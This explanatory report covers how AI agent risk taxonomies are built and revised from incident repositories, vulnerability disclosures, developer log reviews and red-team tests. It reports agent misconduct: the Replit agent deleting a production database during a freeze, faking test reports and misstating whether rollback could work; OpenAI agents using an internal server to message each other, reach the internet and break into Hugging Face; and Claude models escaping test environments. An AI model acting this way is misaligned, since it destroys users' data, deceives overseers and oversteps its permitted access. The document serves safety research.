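# Revising AI agent risk taxonomies from incidents, red-team findings and deployment reports

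## What does it mean to revise a risk taxonomy from the bottom up?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. The tools may be a command line, a web browser or a company's database, so an agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation. A risk taxonomy sorts the ways such a system can fail or cause harm into categories, usually arranged as a tree with broad categories at the top and narrower ones beneath. Developers write concrete test and training scenarios from the lowest-level categories, called leaves. Revising the tree from the bottom up means reading reports of what agents did and changing the categories where the observed cases do not fit.

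The tree below has two branches and four leaves. The leaves are shortened from *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

- Failures of behaviour
  - Approval bypass: the agent directly carries out an action that a person should have reviewed first.
  - Action scope overreach: the agent does more than the user meant, such as deleting important directories after a vague request to clean up temporary files.
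- Failures of output
  - Unauthorised disclosure: the agent reveals private or confidential information.
  - Unverified information: the agent presents false or unchecked statements as fact, such as a claim that a fix works when no test supports it.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The running example is an incident from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the events from Lemkin's posts. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he was calling the service addictive and had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding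 bugs with invented data and false test reports. He then found that it had deleted his production database, which held live business records.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody, including the agent, was to change anything. By SaaStr's own account, the deleted data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and there had been eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes. (The Register reports the eleven warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.) When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run database commands without permission and had "panicked", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune (2025) adds that the supposed panic followed empty query results. These replies are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data,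 because a language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause.

In a second failure, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. On 19 July he tried one and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

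On 20 July, by Lemkin's account, the agent broke another freeze within seconds of his posting that freezes were impossible to enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion the same day, calling it "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Masad announced an automatic split between development and production databases and a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch code, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Both sides agree that the deletion happened, but many of the other details rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's current documentation gives each published application its own production database. Publishing still applies structural changes from the development database, including deleted tables, to the production database, so the split reduces the risk to live data but does not eliminate it.

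### What a category classifies

Four different things in this story could each become a category.

| Unit | In the Replit case |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent ran destructive commands on live data during a freeze |
| Cause | Uncertain; the agent's own text blamed panic over empty query results |
| Vulnerability | Development work and live data shared one database, and nothing in the platform enforced a freeze |
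| Harm | Some 2,400 records were missing until the rollback, and the owner lost time and trust |

Whether the deletion is classified by harm, vulnerability or the agent's behaviour determines how the category can be used. If it is classified by harm, it belongs with every other loss of data, including a case where an attacker's web page tricks an agent into wiping a disk, although the defences have little in common. If it is classified by vulnerability, the fix is to separate the databases, which is an engineering change and offers no target for model training. If it is classified by behaviour, it is a case of an agent acting against a standing instruction, and a developer can write a scenario in which the right response is to stop and ask.

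Many published lists mix these units. *AgentDoG* (2026), the predecessor of the framework quoted above, objects that earlier lists put prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side. Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, describes where a risk comes from, while unauthorised access describes how a risk shows in behaviour. One incident can be both, so two people may label it differently without either being wrong. The eight categories that Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) use for their tests in *OPENAGENTSAFETY* also mix units, with data loss, an outcome, listed alongside unsafe code execution, a behaviour. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, make the unit of classification the first requirement of a taxonomy because errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable. Their own unit is a breakdown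 between an agent and the people who use or encounter it.

A developer can also keep several units and label each separately. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 records of agent runs for testing safety detectors, labels every unsafe run by where the risk entered, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Its taxonomy has 8 leaf categories for the source of the risk, 14 for the failure and 10 for the harm, and each run receives one primary label from each group. This avoids confusing source with behaviour, but allowing only one failure mode per run can leave other failures unrecorded. In the Replit case, the deletion would take the label and the false statement about rollback would probably get none, though that statement might have led Lemkin to lose the data for good.

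Reports also differ in whether harm occurred. An incident here means a reported event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, compares the Replit deletion with a June 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The deletion is realised harm because someone lost something. The email is a demonstrated attack, since researchers showed that it was possible but no source documents a customer who was harmed by it. Both can justify a leaf in the taxonomy, but a combined count measures neither realised harm nor demonstrated attacks.

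### What developers do with the tree

Gaps in a risk tree matter most when the tree is used to generate training scenarios. For each training example, the pipeline in AgentDoG 1.5 draws one risk source, one failure mode and one harm from the tree. A planner then sketches a user's task, the available tools, the sequence of steps and the point where the risk enters. Later stages write out the full run, in which the agent either handles the risk or fails, and automatic checks discard runs whose behaviour does not match their labels. The enlarged tree has 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, which makes 3,465 possible combinations, though many are implausible.

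Vijayvargiya and colleagues used their categories to plan tests. They wrote 80 seed tasks by hand and had a language model vary the social setting, which brought the total to 356. A third use of categories is labelling failures after the fact, where fine categories are much harder to apply than a verdict of safe or unsafe. When human reviewers audited ATBench, they corrected 5 verdicts and 165 category labels.

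Those labels are used to train detectors, models that read an agent's run and flag what went wrong. The best AgentDoG 1.5 detector for this diagnosis identified the right risk source in 75.2% of ATBench's unsafe runs, but the right failure mode in only 27.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which did not have the special training, identified the right failure mode in 13.5%. The categories themselves may cause some of the difficulty. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which announces the second version of the company's taxonomy, attributes poor labels and less reliable detection to heavily overlapping categories.

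If a failure type has no leaf in the tree, the generator never plans a scenario for it, because it can only draw on what the tree contains. In the AgentDoG 1.5 tree, one missing failure mode removes 165 combinations of source and harm. The pipeline balances the data by thinning out common categories and keeping rare ones, but this does not help because it can only balance labels that exist. A few examples of the missing type may be included under a neighbouring leaf, and a model may generalise from neighbouring types well enough to behave properly. But when the tests come from the same tree as the training data, they contain no case that would show whether it does.

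Kumar and colleagues measured such a gap by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 prompt-injection tests. The tests involved three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, and every test was triggered by an attacker. The registry holds 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered. InjecAgent's designers set out to test injections, so this isn't a flaw in their work, but a developer who relied on it alone could pass an agent that deletes a database without any attacker being involved.

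### Top-down and bottom-up

A top-down taxonomy derives its categories from theory, policy or threat modelling, which means reasoning in advance about what could go wrong. Li and colleagues describe their taxonomy as top-down because they began with the causal chain of a failure and divided it. *PASTABench* (2026), another set of tests for agent safety, takes its 5 categories and 13 subcategories from established safety frameworks for engineered systems. A top-down taxonomy can include failures nobody has seen yet, and its designers can keep the categories from overlapping.

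A bottom-up taxonomy starts from cases. Wang and colleagues argue for this approach because threat models and staged failures describe what a system might do, while their readers need to know which failures recur in use. They read 695 documented incidents and grouped them into 12 failure modes. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots that a user supervises at every turn, so the 12 modes are not specific to highly autonomous systems. They concede that public repositories record the interaction between person and agent unevenly, which limits the categories such evidence can support.

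In practice, most taxonomies mix the two approaches. Wang and colleagues found their 12 modes in the incidents but arranged them under three stages of interaction adapted from existing design guidelines. *HINTBench* (2026) starts with real agent runs that went wrong without any attack, then sorts the failures by which of five basic constraints on correct execution the agent violated. For agents that act in physical space, *EMBGuard* (2026) draws risk types such as fire and electrical hazards from incident reports and safety guidelines, using a United States injury database and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. This is also bottom-up, but the evidence comes from ordinary human accidents.

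Some new categories come from examining what an agent can do rather than from the bottom up. AgentDoG 1.5 adds categories for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, based on what these agents can access that earlier ones could not, namely repositories, approval settings and persistent sessions. A category called "destructive workspace mutation" could have come from a series of deleted projects or from noticing that the agent has permission to delete them, but only the deleted projects would be evidence that the failure happens.

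### Five operations on a tree

Any revision can be broken down into five operations, including adding, splitting and merging leaves. Adding creates a leaf for cases that no existing leaf describes. Cisco's second version adds a whole branch, Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go off course with no identifiable outside instruction, and the Replit deletion is one of its examples. Splitting divides a leaf whose cases differ in some way that matters. Wang and colleagues separated failures in which the user had no chance to intervene from those in which the intervention or handover failed. Merging joins leaves that describe the same thing. Cisco merged prompt injection with jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, because researchers could not agree which was which in the hardest cases.

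Redefining a leaf means keeping it but changing what it covers. For example, AgentDoG 1.5 keeps the general failure of trusting a tool's output without checking it, and specifies that for coding agents this includes test results, build logs and the side effects of shell commands. A leaf is retired when no new cases fit it or when another leaf now covers them.

Merging, splitting and retiring leaves affect existing labels differently. After a merge, a simple substitution updates the old labels. After a split, somebody has to reread every case under the old leaf, and the original report may not contain the detail needed to choose between the new ones. Retiring a leaf causes errors if its code is reused. Cisco's taxonomy used OB-002 for jailbreak in its first version and uses it for Agentic Autonomy Failures in its second, so anyone who pools labels from both versions by code will count two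 unrelated things as one. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem for incident records by never reassigning an identifier, and the same rule would suit leaves.

### From failure to trained model

Bottom-up revision is a loop that starts when an agent fails and somebody reports it. After Replit's agent failed, Lemkin posted about it, journalists wrote the story up, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page now lists the event under 18 July 2025. Coders compare the report with others and either assign it to an existing leaf or revise the tree. A person or a model then writes scenarios from the leaf, such as one where a coding agent under a freeze gets an empty query result and has the power to overwrite the database. Developers train a model on some scenarios and test it on others, then release it into new settings, where it fails in new ways and the loop begins again. Replit began separating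 its own databases within days, without using a taxonomy. That repair protects Replit's customers, but other developers' agents learn from the failure only if it also goes through the full loop.

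## Which sources record how agents fail, and what does each leave out?

A failure can change a taxonomy only if somebody notices it and reports it in enough detail for a coder to classify it. In the Replit case, the missing data belonged to Lemkin, who noticed quickly and had an audience to tell. Many failures have no such witness, and when a failure is reported, what gets recorded depends on who reports it. Journalists usually establish who was harmed, while security researchers explain how to reproduce the flaw. Often only the developer can see every command the agent ran, and the developer decides what to publish.

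### General repositories

The AI Incident Database is a general repository. Its *Incident 1604* covers a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The entry gives a short description, the parties said to have built, deployed and been harmed by the system, the AI systems involved, one incident date and links to twelve published reports. Three are statements by the two companies, and journalists and outside researchers wrote the rest. An editor adds dated notes as facts emerge. A new entry requires a report published elsewhere. The database accepts a case without one only as a "variant" of an incident it already lists, with the same causes, harms and AI system.

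The entry has no field for the agents' tools, instructions or required approvals, so a coder has to find these in the linked reports. Kumar and colleagues point to two optional sets of labels that partly fill this gap. One separates realised from potential harm and includes a judgement of the system's autonomy. The other links a system's goals and methods to known or possible causes of failure. Because both sets are optional, a search on them finds only the incidents that someone has labelled.

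AIAAIC, a second repository, covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. Its curators select cases by hand and include controversies as well as incidents, so an entry need not involve a malfunction. They record each case's risk, harm, sector, system and governance issues. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds its dataset from about 5,000 reports in the AI Incident Database and more than 4,500 in AIAAIC. These are counts of reports, and one incident can have dozens.

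The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software, without human selection, to gather news stories, group those about the same event and label each group an incident or a hazard. It also records the harm, severity, people affected and geography. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes a summary written by a language model, a reason for the label and a warning not to treat the contents as the OECD's official view. The summary attributes the breach to misconfigured test environments. It omits two faults in the models' behaviour that Anthropic had also named by then.

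The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause, domain and severity. This makes them easier to compare, but the tracker collects no cases of its own, so it has the same gaps as the database.

RiskNet shows in more detail what collection from news keeps and drops. Its largest source is an archive of 674 million articles. It uses a keyword filter to select those about AI, then a language model to identify the ones that describe an event. To qualify, an article must identify an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. Zhang and colleagues label the rest "discussion" and keep them apart from the incident records. The required details make it possible to tell when two articles describe the same event, but the rule excludes articles about things agents do all the time if they don't mention a particular occasion. The model extracts the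 cause, course and outcome of each event from the articles that pass, but there is no field for an agent's permissions.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry to record these missing mechanisms. They found 602 candidates by searching 17 kinds of source, including the incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, press coverage and legal records. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, shared sources and quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records.

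Each record needs a web page that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. The team keeps another 52 leads separate and leaves them out of all counts because they had no retrievable support. Of the 487 records, 30 rely on secondary reports because the original source was unavailable. Readers can use the quotations to check where a claim came from, but a quoted claim can still be false.

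Three separate fields do most of the work.

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent (380 records); an attacker, with the AI as target (69); a person relying on the AI's output (36); nobody, because the source only drew out a response (2) |
| How the event surfaced | An attack or attempt in the wild; a safety failure without an attacker; a responsible disclosure; a research demonstration |
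| Whether harm was realised | Yes, only if a real party suffered a consequence |

Harm has its own field because the way an event surfaced usually, but not always, shows whether it did harm. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, so the demonstration itself did harm. Another field records how much independence the agent exercised in the event, not how much its maker advertises. The Replit agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, within a coding task that Lemkin had delegated.

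Each record represents one disclosure, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a flaw that harmed nobody. The records also leave out deepfakes, audits of biased output, systems that decide who is eligible for a loan or a job, and jailbreaks that produce only text.

The worst gaps are in the fields that scenario writers most need. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not state whether any safeguard held or failed. The field for the tools an agent could use is "unknown" in all 487. Information on the agent's authority, whether the action could be reversed, and financial loss was too patchy to analyse. Someone writing a test from a record of an agent deleting something would therefore have to invent the permissions and approval steps that made the deletion possible. In 113 records, the trigger is in a residual category because it fits none of the named families. Collection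 also relied on English-language searches, and the records are not coded by country or language, so nobody can measure what the searches missed.

One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see those labels, so the review caught omissions but did not test whether two people would label the cases the same way. The paper also declares a conflict of interest. Its authors work for a company that sells agent-security products and benefits from a finding that existing tests overlook real failures. The quotations and source links partly offset these weaknesses because an outsider can use them to check any single record, but not to identify cases the team did not look for.

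### Users and security researchers

Developers often complain about coding agents in the tools' public issue trackers on GitHub. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used these complaints to study failures in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because their trackers were full of interface bugs, local setup errors and similar problems. The other 13 supplied 16,586 issues. Three language models screened these and kept 789. The first author and two annotators then read those and confirmed 547 as safety failures, after removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational effect.

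For each case they recorded what the user wanted, what the agent did, signs of its autonomy, contributing factors, severity and consequences. They combined the issues with 185 research papers to build a taxonomy of 33 risk types, and allowed one issue to carry several labels. Two annotators trained on 100 issues and then labelled samples of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author reached a kappa of 0.93 on one sample and 1.00 on the other. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect. The agreement is strong, but it covers only the issues people read. Screening by the three models would have removed any failure described in words they did not recognise.

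The two bodies of evidence barely resemble each other.

| Failure type | GitHub issues | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint or instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 100 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing a software package that does not exist | 1 | 6 |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that researchers have neglected the failures that users meet most often. The first three rows clearly support this, but the last row suggests that issue counts are a poor measure of how often failures occur. In one of the six papers, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and found more than 205,000 different invented package names. The failure was common in those tests but produced only one issue, probably because an invented package usually fails to install and the user corrects it without reporting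 it.

Complaints also leave out failures that users don't notice. In one issue, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30. If the overcharge had been smaller, the developer might not have reported it. Selective reporting also affects the severity ratings. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 cases high or critical, but people are more likely to report a lost month of work than a clumsy edit.

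Public issues often omit the user's exact prompt, for privacy or because it concerns a private project, so the study does not try to infer how the prompt contributed to the failure. The omission makes the issues much less useful for training, because a scenario about an agent that ignores an instruction needs to include the instruction and anything the user said later that might have seemed to relax it.

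Security researchers look for flaws in released products, tell the vendor and publish an account of how an attacker could use them. These responsible disclosures make up 199 of the registry's 487 records, more than arrive by any other route. They usually identify the product and the method of attack precisely, but they rarely establish that anyone was harmed. A search for exploitable flaws is unlikely to find an agent that deletes a database unprompted. The number of disclosures also depends on the habits of those who publish them. One independent research site is the registry's largest source, and a vendor with a mature disclosure programme will have more recorded flaws than one without.

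A disclosure can also describe a real event but omit what matters for a taxonomy of behaviour. In the events leading to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a package server, which stores the software that other programs install. OpenAI reported the flaws to the server's maker. Patching them closes that route for everyone, but the flaw report need not explain why agents working on a test looked for a way out.

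### Developers' own investigations

Developers can examine session logs, which record what a user asked and what an agent said and did. Two investigations in 2026 show how much information these logs contain and how long it can go unread.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to 12 May. During a training run, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents on the internal package server. Others began to use the server as a message board and found a way through it to the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. Staff who handled a server outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, so they rebuilt the server and cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents stuck on very hard tests then found another way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers.

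Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were behind the attack. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July, which its editor inferred from Hugging Face's account. A single date field cannot record both the attack and the two months of warning signs before it.

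OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a model was assigned to break into a fictional target and told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's search, these cases would probably not have entered any public database.

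The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth case, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had accidentally disabled its intended target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test kept it from stopping. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

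| Case | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026, with first signs on 12 May | By Hugging Face before 16 July; by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic cases | Earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet but much weaker evidence about other failures, because a search of logs finds the type of failure its designers already had in mind. An agent that wrecks files inside its own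 test environment, or reports that a test passed when the test never ran, leaves no web address to flag.

The company's explanation also changed. In July it judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, that they had acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. The Replit agent's talk of panic raises the same problem of relying on a model's account of itself. Someone classifying the cases from the July account would put them under a vulnerability, the badly sealed test environment, while someone using the September account could put them under a type of behaviour that developers can train against.

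These delays arose from how transcripts were reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and that tests built by outside partners were the weakest area. Outsiders now check part of the record. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own report on the alignment problems in the OpenAI case, and METR has access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

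OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure procedure, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The company commits to publishing simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve third parties may take longer. OpenAI announced the procedure on 16 September along with six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October. They included uploads of data to public websites without the user's permission. The deadlines help only after someone has flagged a case, so the procedure can still miss cases that nobody recognises.

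Developers also publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. Each case starts with a person who has bad intentions, and the model may have done just what that person asked. Such reports can inform categories of misuse, but they offer little evidence about agents that fail an honest user.

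### Red-team engagements and internal tests

Red-team tests are planned, so the testers know the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, and can calculate how often an agent fails. Incident reports almost never allow this calculation. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, cites Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which found that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve without escaping. The rate is for that setup, and ordinary users may rarely create similar conditions.

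Testers can also test only situations they have thought of. Before July, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It built one after learning of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. No incident report can provide repetition on this scale. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

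Tests can cause real incidents too. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing it, and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. A taxonomy team that files every test result under demonstrated attacks would misclassify this case.

Most of what internal testing finds stays unpublished. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills. In each, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round safeguards or leaving a test environment. Some incidents happened in real use and others in testing, some of which was meant to provoke misbehaviour. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not yet known to have caused real-world harm.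 Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a total this large.

The ratio of the registry's 487 records to this total, about one in a hundred, is not a reliable estimate of the share of failures the public sees. The registry merges repeated reports into single events and requires a public source, while the larger figure appears to count individual episodes, many of which may be the same failure repeated. The total is also consistent with Anthropic's scan, which ruled out further break-ins as serious as the four but did not rule out milder episodes. If the sources are right, though, developers hold far more evidence that could suggest new categories than outsiders can read.

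### What each source can show

| Source | What triggers a record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | Published reports, selected by people | That an event reached the public, who was involved and what harm followed | Unpublished failures; in most entries, the agent's tools and permissions |
| OECD monitor | News stories, selected by software | Which events the press is covering, by harm and place | Causes that the coverage missed or that emerged later |
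| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An existing AI Incident Database record | How the same incidents divide by cause, domain and severity | Anything the original database lacks |
| Agent Incident Registry | A public source with a supporting quotation | Who acted, how the event surfaced and whether harm was realised | How often agents fail; in most records, whether safeguards worked |
| Users' GitHub issues | A user who notices a failure and complains | Failures in everyday work without an attacker | Failures that users miss or quietly fix; often the exact prompt |
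| Vulnerability disclosures | A researcher who finds a flaw in a product | A feasible attack and the route it takes | Usually, whether anyone suffered harm; failures without an attacker |
| Developers' investigations | An alert, an outside event or a planned search of logs | The full sequence of actions, including cases the victims never noticed | Failures the search was not designed to find; whatever the company withholds |
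| Red-team engagements and internal tests | A planned attempt to make the agent fail | Failure rates under known conditions, with repeated trials | Rates in ordinary use; situations the testers did not think of |

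## How do incident reports become categories?

Researchers usually turn reports into categories by open coding, a method from the social sciences. They read a set of cases without a fixed list of labels, write a short description of each and group similar descriptions. Once the groups stop changing, they write a codebook of definitions and decision rules and use it to label the remaining cases. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described each step when they published their 12 failure modes in November 2026.

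### Selecting the cases

The team started with 3,754 records as of 17 June 2026, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. Neither repository reliably marks which systems are agents, so the team searched for incidents involving agents in three ways. First, they took product names from AIAAIC, checked more than 400 by hand against their definition of an agent, and collected every incident involving the 98 that met it. They also added incidents the repositories had tagged "agentic" and incidents with "agent" or "bot" in the title. The three searches found 979 records, and removing duplicates left 950.

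Two of the researchers then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255, leaving 695. In 135 of the excluded cases the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

These exclusions limit what the taxonomy can contain. A flaw that a security researcher demonstrated but nobody exploited does not count as an actual failure, so no failure mode can be based on demonstrated attacks alone. The taxonomy also excludes failures that happen entirely among agents, unless they affect a person.

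### From descriptions to failure modes

The team filled in a sheet for every remaining incident with a summary, the setting, the people affected, the type of agent, the failure and its consequences. The two researchers then drew 200 incidents at random for open coding. For each one they wrote a short description of what had broken down between the agent and the people involved, and assigned it to one of three stages of interaction. Within each stage they grouped descriptions that shared a pattern, and each group became a candidate failure mode.

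The whole team compared the candidate modes with the incidents assigned to them. They merged modes that described the same breakdown, split modes that covered more than one, and rewrote definitions when an incident didn't clearly fit any one of them. After each revision, the two researchers recoded the 200 incidents to test the new definitions. The definitions stopped changing after more than sixteen rounds.

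The incidents below show how the team drew some of the boundaries. The middle column paraphrases the breakdown.

| Incident | What broke down | Final mode |
|---|---|---|
| A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds | Nobody had time to react | No timely intervention |
| An OpenClaw agent went on deleting a user's emails after she told it several times to stop | The user reacted, but the agent did not stop | Intervention or handoff failure |
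| OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had asked it to find cheap ones | The agent did more than the user asked | Boundary violation |
| Snapchat's My AI denied having a user's location, then named the nearest McDonald's | The user could not tell what the agent had access to | Boundary violation |

The team originally put the first two incidents in a single mode, but split it because the users had different options. A faster stop button might have helped the owner of the inbox, but nobody could have pressed one in time to save the database. The last two incidents show a merge. The team had kept a separate group for users who could not tell what an agent could access or do, but decided that these cases and the unrequested purchases were the same breakdown seen from different positions, because in both the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated.

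That merge is debatable. A developer might have kept the two apart, because an agent that misstates its access needs different training examples from one that spends money without permission. But the merge is reasonable for Wang and colleagues' purpose, which was to explain what users can see and control.

The codebook lists the Replit deletion as an example of insufficient control, because Lemkin had set a constraint and could not enforce it. This label describes the user's position, so a developer writing a training scenario from it would have to work out what the agent did. The codebook also requires observable evidence from the source reports and rules out inferred intentions or mental states, so a coder would disregard the agent's statement that it had panicked.

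### Measuring agreement

A category is of little use if two people reading the same report disagree about whether it applies. Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that coders would reach by guessing:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and C is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 reports is a boundary violation.

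| | Coder 2 says yes | Coder 2 says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1 says yes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder 1 says no** | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 reports, so A is 0.80. Each says yes to 40% of the reports, so by chance both would say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them and no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. C is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Kappa can be low for a rare category even when coders agree on most reports. Suppose two coders review 100 reports. Both say yes to 2, both say no to 92, and each says yes alone to 3. They agree on 94% of the reports, but mostly on those where the category obviously does not apply. Because each coder says yes only 5% of the time, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.37.

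Once their codebook was stable, the two researchers independently labelled the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. An incident can have several modes, so Wang and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each mode.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents, out of 695 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 0.92 |
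| | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 0.74 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 0.89 |
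| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 0.81 |

These are high figures for such varied material. The lowest is for behavioural drift, where a coder has to judge a change over weeks from reports that may describe only a few moments. Drift is also uncommon, so a few disagreements lower kappa considerably. If each coder had found 11 cases of drift among the 139 incidents and they had agreed on eight, kappa would be about 0.70 even though they differed on only six incidents.

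The two coders in this test had written the definitions themselves and discussed them through more than sixteen rounds, so they shared a great deal of understanding that the codebook doesn't record. A developer who has only the codebook may agree with them less often. Most agreement figures have this limitation. A high kappa also doesn't show that the categories are useful, since two people can agree perfectly on a distinction that doesn't matter.

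### Checking what the search missed

The search had left 2,775 records unread. Wang and colleagues screened a random sample of 280 by the same rules and found 23 relevant incidents (8.2%). All 23 fitted an existing mode, which they take as a sign of saturation, the point at which further cases no longer require new categories.

The check shows that the search was incomplete, since about one in twelve unread records belonged in the corpus. It also gives some evidence that the list of modes was complete for these repositories, although a rare mode could easily be missing from only 23 cases. New cases fit more easily into broad modes, so a list of 12 broad modes will look complete sooner than a list of 50 narrower ones.

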